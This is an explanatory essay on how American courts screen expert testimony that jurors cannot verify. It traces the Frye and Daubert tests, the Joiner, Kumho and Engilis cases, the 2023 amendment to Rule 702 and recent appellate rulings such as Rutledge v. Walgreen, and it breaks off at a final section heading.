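# How courts screen expert testimony that jurors cannot verify

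## Why courts rely on experts whom jurors cannot check

Expert testimony is evidence that a witness with special knowledge, such as a physician, an engineer or a fingerprint examiner, gives to help a court decide a question outside ordinary experience. Courts in the United States hear it in criminal prosecutions and in civil suits, where a plaintiff seeks money or another remedy from a defendant. The trier of fact decides what happened. It is usually a jury of laypeople and sometimes a judge alone, and it seldom has the training to check the expert's claims.

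An ordinary, or lay, witness testifies mainly about what she saw or heard. In federal courts, Rule 701 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as printed by Counsel Stack, allows her to offer an opinion only if it rests on her own perception, helps the jury and draws on no specialised knowledge. For example, a neighbour may say that a car was going fast, but not that a chemical caused a tumour, because that opinion requires specialised knowledge.

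An expert may give an opinion about a patient she met only because of the lawsuit. Dillon (2018) explains in *Expertise on Trial* that experts may also base their opinions on material that the rules would otherwise keep from the jury, such as hearsay. The bar for qualifying as an expert is low. Knowledge, skill, experience, training or education is enough, and courts have accepted experts on drug dealers' slang and on the emergency evacuation of disabled people. Courts do reject some experts, though. One court refused to let a specialist in paved-road bicycle races testify about the proper standard of care in mountain-bike races.

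The parties choose and pay their own expert witnesses. English courts once picked jurors who already knew the trade in question, or called skilled people to advise the judge, but experts retained by one side replaced both practices during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Complaints soon followed. The most common, according to Haack's *Trials & tribulations* (2003), has been that unscrupulous lawyers bring in venal scientists who will testify to whatever the case demands. As early as 1858, the Supreme Court remarked that a litigant could obtain opposite expert opinions in any amount. Lawyers also look for specialists whose honest views already suit the client, so two sincere witnesses can make jurors think a field is evenly split when the split is really ninety to ten.

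### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence at all, and the jury then decides weight, which is how much the admitted evidence counts.

Under Rule 702, as quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the party offering expert testimony (the proponent) must show the judge that four things are more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard) before the testimony can be admitted: the expert's knowledge will help the trier of fact, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The judge's duty to keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury is called gatekeeping. Judges once did this by asking whether the expert's field generally accepted the method (the Frye test).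 Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have had to examine reliability themselves.

In a civil trial, the preponderance standard applies to two separate questions. The judge decides whether the expert's method is more likely than not reliable, and the jury later decides whether the plaintiff's whole claim is more likely than not true. A judge can therefore correctly admit an opinion that the jury then finds unpersuasive.

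The boundary between the judge's role and the jury's has still caused confusion. In *Daubert* the justices named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction of the jury as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Some readers took this to mean that judges should admit shaky opinions and let jurors sort them out. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, describes that reading as a mistake. Those means are for testimony that the judge has already ruled admissible. Admission also doesn't guarantee that testimony is reliable, because a judge need not make any findings under Rule 702 unless the opposing party objects. Dillon points out that lawyers decide whether to object for tactical reasons that may have little to do with how sound the expert is.

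### One opinion on its way to a verdict

Robert Joiner's lawsuit shows the stages. Joiner began work in 1973 as an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in his case, he often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years before. Doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, his parents had smoked, and lung cancer ran in the family. He sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and two makers of transformers, General Electric and Westinghouse. He claimed that the chemicals had "promoted" a cancer that would otherwise have developed many years later or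 never.

Jurors could not tell from experience whether PCB exposure had contributed to Joiner's cancer, so he needed experts. Today the federal rules of civil procedure require a hired expert to sign a written report before trial. The report gives each opinion and the reasons for it, the expert's qualifications and fee, and the cases in which the expert has testified over the previous four years. The other side's lawyers can then question the expert under oath outside the courtroom, in a deposition. Two physicians supported Joiner in their depositions. One of them, Arnold Schecter, thought it more likely than not that the cancer was "causally linked to cigarette smoking and PCB exposure".

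Next comes the pre-trial challenge. The defendants asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without trial because there is nothing for a jury to decide, and argued that Joiner had no admissible evidence of causation. They attacked the studies behind the opinions. In the animal work, researchers had injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into infant mice, which then developed a different type of cancer from Joiner's. Joiner also relied on four studies of exposed people:

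- Researchers at an Italian capacitor plant counted more lung cancer deaths than expected but saw no grounds for linking them to exposure there.
- At Monsanto's own PCB plant the excess was not statistically significant, and the investigators suggested no link.
- A study of Norwegian cable workers concerned mineral oil and made no mention of PCBs.
- A group in Japan had been exposed to PCBs but had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

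The trial judge excluded the experts and ended the case. An appeals court reversed him, reasoning that a judge should check whether testimony is legally reliable and leave the jury to decide which of two competing experts is correct. In December 1997 the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It held that no rule requires a court to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so, though it left open a related question about two derivatives of PCBs. The appeals court would have let the jury weigh the inference from mice to humans, but the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to treat it as a question of admissibility and keep Schecter's testimony on PCBs from the jury.

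If the judge had let Schecter testify, Joiner's lawyer would probably have asked him on direct examination about his training, the studies and his conclusion. The judge would probably have avoided calling him an "expert" in front of the jury because, as the National Academies note, federal appeals courts have warned that the word can sound like the court's endorsement. On cross-examination, the defendants' lawyer would have asked about his fee, the cigarettes and the mice. The defendants would then have called their own expert, perhaps with equally good credentials, to tell the jury that the same studies did not support Schecter's conclusion.

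Before jurors deliberate, the judge usually tells them that they may accept or reject an expert's opinion, and should give it the weight they think it deserves in view of the expert's training, the reasons offered and the other evidence. The jurors deliberate in private and normally give no reasons for their verdict, so nobody outside the room learns whether they followed the argument about infant mice or simply preferred one doctor to the other.

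### Hand's question and Brewer's answer

In a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article, Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later a widely admired federal judge, asked how a jury can decide between two experts whose conflicting opinions are "founded upon an experience foreign to their own" (quoted in New York Law Journal, 2020). Courts call experts because jurors are not competent to judge such matters themselves. Hand thought the practice of having each party call its own experts was an anomaly and wanted neutral advisers instead.

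Jurors can judge an eyewitness's credibility without having seen the crime because they know what makes an eyewitness reliable (she was there, the light was good, her sight is normal) and can understand evidence about each point. They cannot judge a toxicologist in the same way, because what makes a reading of four epidemiological studies reliable is itself a technical question. Saks (2023), who calls Hand's puzzle the "expert dilemma", regards relying on jurors to judge experts' credibility as "more of an illusion than a solution". He extends the puzzle to the judge, who has to separate sound opinions from unsound ones with hardly more training than the jury.

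In a 1998 article on what he called intellectual due process, the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued, as Dillon reports it, that a court must not reach its findings arbitrarily. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red or green, it would be right about half the time, but everyone would still reject the verdict because the court had no justification for it, even when it was correct. Brewer then asked whether a layperson who must choose between two scientists has any better basis for the choice than a coin toss.

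Brewer considered four ways a juror might choose between opposing experts. She might assess the science herself, but by assumption she lacks the knowledge. She might look for breaches of general rationality, such as self-contradiction, but Brewer thought a layperson could catch only a small share of experts' errors, and almost never those in complex statistics. He dismissed demeanour as arbitrary because there is no reason to think that a persuasive manner goes with a well-founded opinion. He found credentials more promising but saw two problems. A novice can learn which credentials matter only from other experts, whose standing she must also take on trust. And opposing experts often have about equal credentials, which gives her no basis for choosing between them. In Dillon's retelling of the PCB dispute, both of the plaintiff's doctors are tenured professors with national reputations, and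 the reader has to imagine two more, equally distinguished, who read the same studies and reach the opposite view.

Brewer's conclusion applies only to competing experts who are sincere and have roughly equal credentials. He argued that a nonexpert choosing between two such experts will on average do no better than by tossing a coin. His remedy was a decision-maker wearing "two hats", with both legal authority and scientific competence.

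### What a novice can still use

Three years later, the philosopher Alvin Goldman was less pessimistic about the same problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argued that a novice who cannot judge the science may still have indirect evidence about the scientists. He listed five sources of it: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

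Goldman argued that a listener can learn something from a debate between experts even if she cannot verify what they say. If one expert rebuts every piece of the other's evidence and the other never manages to reply, the listener has some reason to infer that the first knows more. Goldman distinguished this from polish, since quick, smooth answers may come from coaching as well as from mastery of the subject. He also cited Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay high prices for it, as in adversarial legal systems.

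Agreement among experts is worth less than a headcount suggests, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Let H be the claim that PCBs can cause lung cancer. Hearing that one expert believes H should shift a listener's odds on H by the ratio

P(expert 1 believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(expert 1 believes H, if H is false).

A second expert who agrees multiplies those odds by a further ratio:

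P(expert 2 agrees with expert 1, if H is true) ÷ P(expert 2 agrees with expert 1, if H is false).

Suppose two experts would each endorse a hypothesis H 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. One endorsement multiplies the odds of H by 4, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 16. But if the second expert goes along with the first 90 per cent of the time whether H is true or not, the second endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, and so would a hundred more from experts who follow the first in the same way. A novice who relies on the number of experts who agree therefore needs some reason to believe that they reached their views at least partly on their own.

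Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to grasp. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He thought track records might be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on that day will see whether the astronomers were right.

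Of the five sources, a trial reliably provides only the exchange of arguments, which is also the one that skilled lawyers can most easily distort. Track records are mostly unavailable. Goldman conceded that a juror cannot look them up, and a list of past cases shows how often an expert has testified, not how often he was right. In a case like Joiner's, an expert may never acquire a record that outsiders could check, because the cause of one man's tumour never becomes plain to everyone. Jurors also cannot gauge agreement among experts when each side presents one witness, because they see an even split whatever the field believes. Credentials do not help them choose in the cases that worried Brewer, where the opposing experts are similarly qualified, and fees often do not help either, since both sides pay.

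Still, the Joiner record counts against the bleakest reading of Brewer. Once someone points it out, as the defendants' lawyers did, a layperson can understand that infant mice injected in the stomach differ from a grown man splashed on the arms, or that a study which never mentions PCBs is poor evidence about PCBs. But Joiner's experts relied on many imperfect studies taken together, and a layperson cannot easily judge whether those add up to a reasonable inference. Even the courts were badly placed to judge this. Justice John Paul Stevens, who declined to join that part of the decision, observed that the experts had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers, that only one of the studies was in the record and that the trial judge had discussed six.

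A juror who finds two experts evenly matched, and has nothing else to go on, does not have to flip Brewer's coin. The plaintiff must prove the claim, so the juror should find for the defendant. This is a principled way to decide the case, but it gives the juror no justified belief about PCBs and makes the outcome depend on who had the burden of proof. Goldman asked only whether a novice can justifiably trust one expert somewhat more than the other. That is close to what a juror needs in a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, but it falls well short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

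Goldman therefore answers Brewer in principle, but in practice only as far as someone puts the indirect evidence before the jury. Courts have several tools that could do this, and they apply them to an opinion like Schecter's in a set order. The written report and the deposition disclose his fee and his reasoning to the opposing lawyers. If those lawyers object, the judge screens the opinion and can consider the views of the wider field and the method's known error rate, which may never carry the same weight with the jury. Cross-examination brings out his interests and the weak steps in his argument. The opposing expert supplies rebuttals that a novice could not think of, and occasionally the judge appoints a neutral expert to give an appraisal that neither side commissioned. Finally, the judge instructs the jurors on how to weigh the testimony, and after that they can consult only one another.

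## The judge's screen: general acceptance and reliability

The judge's screen is the only one of these tools that can keep an opinion from the jury altogether. American courts use either the *Frye* test of general acceptance or the reliability test that replaced it in federal courts, under which the judge examines the data, the method and how the expert applied it in the case. Both tests give the same result for a routine blood-alcohol reading. They can give different results when a sound method is too new to be generally accepted, or when an expert misapplies an accepted method.

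### Frye and the lie detector

In 1922 James Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C. He had confessed, then recanted. His lawyers wanted to call William Marston, a psychologist who had questioned Frye while measuring his systolic blood pressure. Marston believed that lying raises this pressure, and he thought Frye was telling the truth. The trial judge refused to hear him and turned down an offer to run the test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

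An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1923, in an opinion of about two pages. The judges reasoned that a discovery passes through a "twilight zone" between experiment and proof, and held that courts should wait until its underlying principle has gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted Marston's test, so the trial judge had been right to keep it from the jury.

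A judge who applies *Frye* today usually asks first whether the method is new, because most courts that keep the test use it only for novel techniques. If it is, she decides which field the method belongs to and looks for signs that the field accepts it, rather than deciding for herself whether it works. These signs include studies by people other than the inventor, the positions of professional bodies, earlier court rulings and the testimony of scientists with no stake in the method. The field need not be unanimous, but a method that faces serious opposition within it will usually fail the test.

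The general acceptance test is attractive mainly because a judge with no scientific training can find out what scientists think. But Goldman's problem with headcounts applies here, since agreement among a hundred experts who follow one another gives her little more evidence than one expert's opinion.

Whether a technique counts as generally accepted often depends on how broadly the judge defines the relevant field. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), California prosecutors used voiceprints, which are graphs of recorded speech, to identify a man who had made threatening telephone calls. Their only witness on acceptance was a police officer who ran Michigan's voice identification unit. His testimony might have been enough if the field had consisted only of voiceprint examiners. The California Supreme Court wanted the view of the wider scientific community, and held that a man who had built his career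 on the technique could not report that view impartially.

*Frye* can exclude sound work because it is new. In a 1967 murder trial in Florida, prosecutors accused a doctor, Carl Coppolino, of killing his wife with succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that was then thought to leave no trace in a body. A toxicologist devised tests for its breakdown products for the case. A strict reading of *Frye* would have kept the results from the jury, because no field could have accepted tests that hardly anyone had heard of, whatever their merits. An appeals court let the evidence stand anyway, and one of its judges remarked that society need not tolerate a murder until a medical literature has developed around the poison.

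The test can also admit bad work when the people who accept a method earn their living from it. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) gives reason to think that this is common in forensic science. Daniel Capra, a law professor, has been reporter, or chief adviser and drafter, to the federal committee on evidence rules since 1996. After a 2016 report by the President's science advisers and a symposium the next year, he concluded that virtually all forensic disciplines are subjective, rest on premises that nobody has established empirically, and give no indication of how often they are wrong. Shoeprint comparison would still pass the test if the court assessed acceptance by polling shoeprint examiners.

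California, New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, four of the six most populous states, still use versions of the general acceptance test. Federal courts and most other states have moved to some form of the reliability test.

### Daubert and the morning-sickness drug

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none found that the drug caused malformations. The families responded with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause birth defects, and a reanalysis of data from the published human studies. The lower courts excluded their testimony. The appeals court, citing *Frye*,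 stressed that the experts had not published the reanalysis or submitted it for peer review.

In 1993 the Supreme Court held that *Frye* no longer governed federal trials, because Congress had enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975 and Rule 702 did not mention general acceptance. The rule at that time let a qualified expert testify if "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" would assist the trier of fact. The justices drew two requirements from those words, as the Ninth Circuit summarised in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), a lawsuit over a weedkiller. Testimony that will "assist" must be relevant to the question in dispute, and testimony that amounts to "knowledge" must be reliable. To illustrate relevance, the justices explained that an astronomer's evidence about the phases of the moon may help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether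 somebody behaved irrationally that night.

For reliability, the justices suggested four things that a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work and a journal has published it, though the justices accepted that some sound work is too new or of too narrow an interest to be published;
- how often the technique gives a wrong answer, and whether any standards control its use (their example was voiceprints, whose error rates researchers had studied);
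- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it.

None of the four factors is decisive. General acceptance, which had been the whole test, became just one of them. A judge could now admit a technique that few scientists had adopted if good tests supported it, and could exclude a popular one whose error rate nobody had measured. To do either, she had to understand the technique to some extent herself. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer governed, but he doubted that the rules required or allowed judges to become "amateur scientists".

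The Supreme Court described its approach as more liberal than *Frye*, yet the families who had won the argument lost their case. The Ninth Circuit took it back in 1995 and excluded their experts under the new test. None of these experts had studied Bendectin independently of the litigation, and the reanalysis remained unpublished. The judges also made a statistical point. Suppose that a drug multiplies the rate of a birth defect by R. Out of every R cases among exposed children, one would have happened anyway and R − 1 are due to the drug. The chance that the drug caused a particular exposed child's defect is therefore

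(R − 1) ÷ R,

which exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. On this reasoning, a study that finds a 50 per cent increase in risk (R = 1.5) implies a one-in-three chance. That is too low for a plaintiff who must show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury and has no other evidence about the child. The formula assumes that the study measured the risk without bias and that the drug never merely hastens a defect or disease that would have occurred anyway. Courts have not treated 2 as a fixed threshold in every setting.

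### Joiner and Kumho Tire

In *Daubert*, the justices had told judges to focus on an expert's principles and methods and not on the conclusions. *Joiner*, the 1997 PCB case, showed that the two are hard to separate. Both sides accepted that scientists can learn about cancer from animal experiments and studies of workers, but they disagreed about whether these particular experiments and studies supported a conclusion about the cause of an electrician's lung cancer. The Supreme Court held that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may exclude an opinion, even one based on a respectable method, when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

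*Joiner* also settled how closely an appeals court should review a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert testimony. The appeals court had applied an especially strict standard because the judge had excluded the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected this and required the same deferential standard, abuse of discretion, for both kinds of ruling. As a result, two trial judges can reach opposite rulings about the same expert opinion, and an appeals court may have to let both stand.

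It remained unclear whether any of this applied to experts who were not scientists. In July 1993 a tyre blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, killing one passenger and severely injuring others. The family sued the tyre's maker, Kumho, and called Dennis Carlson, an expert in tyre failure. Carlson looked for four physical signs that a tyre had run overloaded or underinflated, such as extra wear on the shoulders of the tread. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect in the tyre. He found traces of all four on this tyre but judged each too slight to count. The tyre was worn bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures, and Carlson could not say whether it had covered more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

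An appeals court thought that *Daubert* covered only scientific testimony and that Carlson was relying on experience. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the judge's gatekeeping duty applies to all expert testimony, and that the judge could exclude Carlson's evidence. The justices doubted that Carlson could use inspection by eye and hand to tell reliably why this tyre had failed, but they did not condemn that way of inspecting tyres in general.

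Because peer review and error rates suit some kinds of expertise badly, the Court let judges choose which *Daubert* factors to use. Its example was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might reasonably ask whether other testers would accept his way of preparing. The general aim was that an expert should show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in professional life. The justices also removed the worst consequence of *Frye*, at least in theory, by writing that acceptance within a field does not show that testimony is reliable if the field itself is unreliable. They gave astrology as an example.

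### The four requirements of Rule 702

In 2000 the rulemakers wrote these three decisions into Rule 702. The rule already required that the expert's knowledge help the trier of fact, and they added requirements for sufficient facts or data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods.

A simple calculation shows how an expert can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose that a driver braked hard, left a skid mark 30 metres long and stopped. An engineer can estimate the speed at the start of the skid with the formula

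speed = √(2 × friction × 9.81 × length of skid),

which gives metres per second. With a friction value of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, the answer is about 20 metres per second, or 45 miles per hour. With 0.4, a plausible value for a wet road, it is about 15 metres per second, or 34 miles per hour. If the limit was 40, the calculation helps the jury, so the engineer meets the first requirement. He fails the second if he guessed the length of the skid from a blurred photograph. The formula is sound physics, so the third gives him no trouble. He fails the fourth if it was raining and he used the dry value. He also fails it if he did everything properly and then swore that the car was travelling at exactly 45.4 miles per hour, because a rough friction value cannot support such a precise answer.

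The current text dates from December 2023. Capra traces it to two complaints, one of them about forensic evidence. In 2016 Eric Lander, who co-chaired the science advisers' project, telephoned him to ask whether the committee could publish a note setting standards for forensic testimony. Capra explained that the committee may publish a note only with an amendment. Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" so that a note could accompany the change.

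Capra eventually drafted a clause that would have barred all experts from overstating their conclusions. He gave the committee a digest showing overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. In one, an appeals court found nothing wrong with testimony that shoeprint identification had an error rate of zero. In another, a trial judge allowed a ballistics expert to declare himself 100 per cent certain. *Daubert* had replaced *Frye* in the federal courts, but the new test had not kept such claims out. The Department of Justice opposed the clause and pointed to its own guidelines on experts' wording. Other critics predicted endless arguments over words such as "definitely".

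The committee compromised by changing the fourth requirement from "the expert has reliably applied" the method to "the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application" of it, which directs the judge's attention to the conclusion itself. An official note adds that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that the judge should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

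The other complaint was that judges were passing their work to the jury. The 2000 amendment required sufficient data and reliable application before testimony could be admitted, but many courts still treated shortcomings in either as questions of weight for the jury. In Capra's analysis, they were in effect applying the wrong part of Rule 104, which governs the judge's preliminary decisions about evidence. Rule 104(b) requires the judge to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find that a fact is true, while Rule 104(a) requires the judge to be persuaded of it herself. Rule 702 falls under 104(a), but readers had to piece that together from a footnote in *Daubert*, an older case and a long official note. The 2023 text therefore states explicitly that the proponent must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets all four requirements.

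Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment changed anything. Debrosse and Patterson (2025), who represent plaintiffs, argue in *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* that the substance is the same and that several courts have applied the rule just as before. Mickus (2025), a defence lawyer who helps to lead a campaign for strict enforcement of the rule, takes the opposite view in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025*. He points to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose judges had repeated since 1988 that the factual basis of an opinion generally affects its credibility, not its admissibility. In 2025 the court upheld the exclusion of an opinion because it had too little factual basis.

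The two positions can be reconciled. The official note describes the amendment as a clarification, so the formal standard is still the one that has applied since 2000. But judges who ignored part of that standard now have to apply it, which is a real change for a plaintiff in the Eighth Circuit.

### One opinion under both tests

The Engilis case shows where the tests differ. From 1990 to 2015 Peter Engilis regularly sprayed the weedkiller Roundup by hand at his three homes in Florida. In 2014 doctors diagnosed him with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, and he later sued Monsanto. He had to prove both general causation, that Roundup can cause this kind of cancer, and specific causation, that it caused his. To prove specific causation, he relied on one oncologist, Andrew Schneider.

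Schneider used differential etiology, a standard method for finding the cause of a patient's illness. The doctor first lists everything that could have caused it ("ruling in"), then uses the evidence to eliminate causes ("ruling out") until the most likely one remains. Schneider ruled in Roundup among other risk factors. He then ruled out obesity and nearly twenty other medical conditions because a fact sheet in the case file described Engilis as "negative" for them, though nobody could establish who had filled in the sheet.

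At a hearing before the judge, Schneider conceded that he had never examined Engilis and could not say whether he was obese. He then changed his argument, testifying that obesity does not cause this cancer. He acknowledged that some studies had found an association, but said his clinical experience had convinced him otherwise and gave no further reasons.

Under a strict version of the general acceptance test, the judge would ask only whether physicians accept differential etiology. They do, so Schneider could have testified, and Monsanto's lawyers would have had to raise obesity in front of the jury. Rule 702 required the judge to also ask whether Schneider had used the method reliably on this patient. The method works by ruling out other causes, and Schneider's reason for ruling out obesity depended on a fact he did not have or a medical claim he did not support. The trial judge excluded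 his opinion. Engilis had no other evidence of specific causation, so his case ended, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2025.

On different facts, the two tests could give the opposite results. Suppose Schneider had relied on a new laboratory technique for detecting a chemical signature of Roundup in cancer cells. Its inventors had tried it on several hundred samples of known origin and made few mistakes, but had not yet published. The technique would fail under *Frye* because no field had had the chance to accept it, but a judge applying the reliability test could admit it based on the trials and their low error rate.

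The contrast is less sharp in practice, because courts in *Frye* states also screen expert opinions under other rules. New York's highest court treats the foundation of an opinion as a separate question from general acceptance. In 2006 it excluded experts who blamed a petrol station worker's leukaemia on benzene, because they had not shown that he received a harmful dose. California's courts require proof that an expert using a new technique followed correct scientific procedures. Since 2012 they have also told trial judges to exclude speculative opinions of every kind. Schneider might well have failed in either state, though not under the general acceptance test.

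### How the appeals courts have applied the amended rule

Some Ninth Circuit decisions had said that judges should apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission. In *Engilis*, the court held that the rule is more liberal than *Frye* but that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". An objection to an expert's basis goes to weight only after the judge has found the basis sufficient. The court said it would have decided the case the same way before the amendment.

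Three months earlier, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, had overturned a verdict on similar grounds in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). EcoFactor, which had a patent on smart thermostats, had sued Google over its Nest devices, and a jury had awarded it $20,019,300. EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, used a well-established approach, estimating what Google would have paid for a licence if the two companies had negotiated one. To support his figure, which the court kept confidential as "$X" per device, he cited three lump-sum licences that EcoFactor had sold to other companies and testified that those companies had agreed to the same rate.

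The licences did not support Kennedy's claim. In one, with the manufacturer Daikin, $X appeared only as the royalty that EcoFactor considered reasonable. The payment clause stated that the amount was not based on sales and was not a royalty. Another, with Schneider Electric, stated that Schneider had not agreed that $X was reasonable. Eight of the ten judges concluded that Kennedy lacked sufficient facts for his claim and ordered a new trial on damages. They also criticised the trial judge, who had given no reasons for admitting the testimony.

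Two judges dissented in part. One concern, according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Gatekeeping Reasserted*, was that the majority had excluded an opinion because it rested on disputed facts, which "are not necessarily insufficient facts". Resolving disputed facts is largely what juries are for. The majority had an answer in this case, because the meaning of an unambiguous contract is a question of law that judges decide anyway. That reasoning does not apply when a judge has to assess a disputed measurement or a witness's memory.

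The Fourth Circuit took a more permissive approach in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (August 2025). The trial judge had excluded an expert's estimate of how much of a toxic gas had reached people living near a chemical plant. Two of the three appeals judges reversed that ruling, with the chief judge dissenting. The majority held that questions about the "factual underpinnings" of an opinion affect its weight, which is close to the position that the 2023 note calls incorrect. It said judges may still exclude unsupported opinions, but not merely because they disagree with an expert's choice of data. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, report that the full court declined to rehear the case. Writing for defence lawyers, they count up to ten of the appeals courts as supporters of strict screening, but their own examples are mixed. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit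 upheld most of the exclusions in a lawnmower case but revived one expert's theory about a missing brake. The same month, the Federal Circuit reinstated two experts in a patent case, over a dissent that cited *EcoFactor*.

The Second Circuit issued the most detailed ruling in July 2026, in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. Families claimed that taking acetaminophen (the active ingredient in Tylenol) during pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Some studies had found an association, but none had established causation, and scientists publicly disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. The trial judge excluded all five of the families' experts on general causation and dismissed about 550 cases.

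The central expert was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health. He applied the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. The criteria include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, whether larger doses go with more disease, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. The only essential criterion is that the exposure must come before the disease. Nobody disputed Baccarelli's qualifications or the standing of the criteria. The trial judge objected to how he applied them, which is a proper ground for exclusion under Rule 702. The appeals judges reviewed her objections and rejected them.

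| Trial judge's objection to Baccarelli | Second Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| He analysed autism and ADHD together, although they are distinct diagnoses. | Epidemiologists often combine related outcomes, and Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had done so in reviewing the drug. |
| No study recorded the doses that the women actually took. | Researchers in the field use days of use as a substitute, and the judge cited no scientific authority that demands exact doses. |
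| Nobody knows the biological process by which the disorders develop. | The criterion calls for a plausible mechanism, not a proven one. |
| Most studies found risk ratios between 1 and 2. | There is no minimum, and epidemiologists accept weaker associations as causal, such as that between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. |
| He discounted a study of siblings that found no effect after allowing for shared genes. | He had explained that such comparisons can understate a real effect, and the study's authors had acknowledged this. |

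The judges reinstated the testimony of Baccarelli and two experts who supported him, without endorsing their conclusions. They upheld the exclusion of the other two experts. One had gone through the Bradford Hill criteria without properly weighing them. The other, a pharmacy professor, had testified that the risk rises after 28 days of use but had not explained how he derived that number from the studies.

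The decision and *Engilis* reached opposite results, but they conflict less than they appear to. Baccarelli gave reasons for each contested step, which the court could compare with what other epidemiologists had written outside the litigation, whereas Schneider and the pharmacy professor had left a step unexplained. The same court still expects more than an expert's word. In another 2026 case, *Cleaveland v. Home Depot USA, Inc*, the Second Circuit upheld the exclusion of a witness who inspected and measured a ladder and blamed an injury on a defect in it, but never tested his theory.

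Still, *Rutledge* gives the general acceptance test a larger part than *Daubert* did. At almost every point, the judges decided whether Baccarelli's reasoning was reliable by asking whether other scientists reason in the same way. Alexander (2026), a defence-side litigator, makes this his main complaint in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, arguing that the court looked at whether the experts' methods were accepted when it should have asked whether they had applied them reliably and had enough evidence. The criticism is partly fair, since widely used methods can be unreliable, as the forensic disciplines show. But the appeals judges did examine the application in detail, and they warned that support in a published article does not by itself make an opinion reliable. It is also hard to see what else a judge could have used, since she has no independent standard for how epidemiologists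 should weigh a study of siblings.

The Second Circuit refused a request by Tylenol's makers and sellers to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. The families still have to prove that the drug caused their own children's autism. One analysis that pooled six studies of autism found an overall risk ratio of 1.19. By the arithmetic that the Ninth Circuit used for Bendectin, the drug would be responsible for about 16 per cent of the cases among exposed children. A family with no other evidence would struggle to prove its case.

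### The proposal to amend Rule 104(a)

The standard of proof now written into Rule 702 also applies to most other decisions about admissibility, as the Supreme Court held in 1987, but Rule 104(a) does not mention it. A lawyer could therefore argue that the standard does not apply to rules that omit it. The 2023 note disclaims that inference, but some people have argued that every future amendment will now have to repeat the standard, according to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

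In May 2026 the committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, voted unanimously to seek public comment on a general solution. The proposal would add a sentence to Rule 104(a) requiring the proponent to establish any preliminary fact by a preponderance of the evidence, unless another rule provides otherwise. A companion change to Rule 104(b) would limit the looser standard, whether a jury could reasonably find the fact, to questions of relevance. Furman reports that some courts have mistaken admissibility requirements for questions of relevance. U.S. Courts is accepting comments until 15 February 2027.

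Rule 702 already contains the standard, so the proposal would not make the test for experts stricter. It would affect other evidence and any future rule that borrows from Rule 702, such as the one the committee has been drafting for AI output.

### Whether strict screening takes the jury's role

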